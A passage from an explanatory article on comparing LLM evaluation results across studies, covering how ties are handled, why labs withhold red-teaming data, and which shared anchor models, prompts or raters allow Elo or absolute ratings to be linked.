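Rater labels let readers estimate sensitivity and check whether a few people supplied most of the votes. The judge's version lets readers see whether two studies used the same judge, even if nobody can run it again.

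Researchers handle ties in several ways. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes giving each model half a win and using the Davidson model, which estimates the chance of a tie directly. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves out Arena votes that marked both responses as bad. If a study publishes its raw votes, others can apply the same rule to both datasets before linking them. If it publishes only ratings, they can't undo how the study handled ties.

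Laboratories have reasons to withhold some of this material. Red-teaming data can contain dangerous instructions, and developers can train on published prompts, which is why the makers of frozen benchmarks keep their prompts private. A laboratory could share the sensitive material with outside researchers under an agreement and publish the rest. Publishing even a few hundred harmless-looking anchor responses would help, but researchers could learn little from them about how judges in the two studies treat the most serious harm.

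### From full retesting to nothing in common

These designs run from the strongest basis for a comparison to the weakest.

| What the studies share | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|
| All models, retested with the same prompts and judges | The models directly |
| Stored responses to the same prompts, which one panel judges again | The models as they responded at the time |
| Three or more varied anchor models, with some prompts and raters | Linked scores, after testing the link |
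| Two anchor models | Linked scores, with a stretch that nobody can test |
| One anchor model | Linked scores, if the scales have the same spread |
| Prompts or raters, but no models | Absolute ratings, if standards stayed the same; Elo scores can't be linked |
| Nothing | Rankings within each study |

Elo scores from two studies can't be linked unless the studies share a model, even if the same raters judged the same prompts in both. Absolute ratings don't require a shared model because each response gets its own score.

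Anthropic's April and December 2022 papers belong in the bottom row because they share no unchanged model and used different workers and live conversations. Adding three of April's models to the December comparison, with 400 votes on each, would have taken 1,200 votes, about 15 per cent of the number of harmlessness votes Anthropic collected that month. Including both the helpful-only model and the evasive HH model could also have shown whether the new instruction only compressed the scale or changed what the workers were measuring.
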